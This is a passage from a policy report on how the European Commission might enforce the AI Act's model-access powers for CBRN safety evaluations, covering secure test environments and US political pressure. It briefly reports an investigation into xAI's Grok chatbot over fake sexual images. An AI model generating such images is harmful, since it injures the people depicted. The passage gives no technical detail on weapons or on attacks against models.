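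Since August the Commission has had the legal power to demand access to models and fine companies that refuse, but practical problems remain. The Office needs somewhere safe to run a model, and a version that will answer questions about biological weapons would be an obvious target for theft. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect such access, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. The test environments it was building in September should help, but the Commission has not publicly used Article 92, so it has yet to show that it can carry out a complete CBRN evaluation.

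### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that matter for CBRN risk are American, and the US administration had already accused the Commission of forcing them to sign the Code. Recalling a leading American model would be a much bigger step than sending a letter with questions, and the Commission might hesitate for political reasons.

The Commission's record under other laws suggests that it will act against American companies. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July it fined Google a total of EUR 890 million under the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms, according to etailment. In November Virkkunen pointed out that several US states were also investigating AI companies,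 which makes it harder to present the EU's questions as an attack on American business.

Those cases concerned harms that people could see, such as fake sexual images and biased search results. A CBRN case would probably rest on a disputed test and a danger that has not materialised, which would make it much harder to defend against a hostile government. The Commission has brought no such case after four months, but its policy of talking first would have produced the same result, so this doesn't show that it gave in to pressure.
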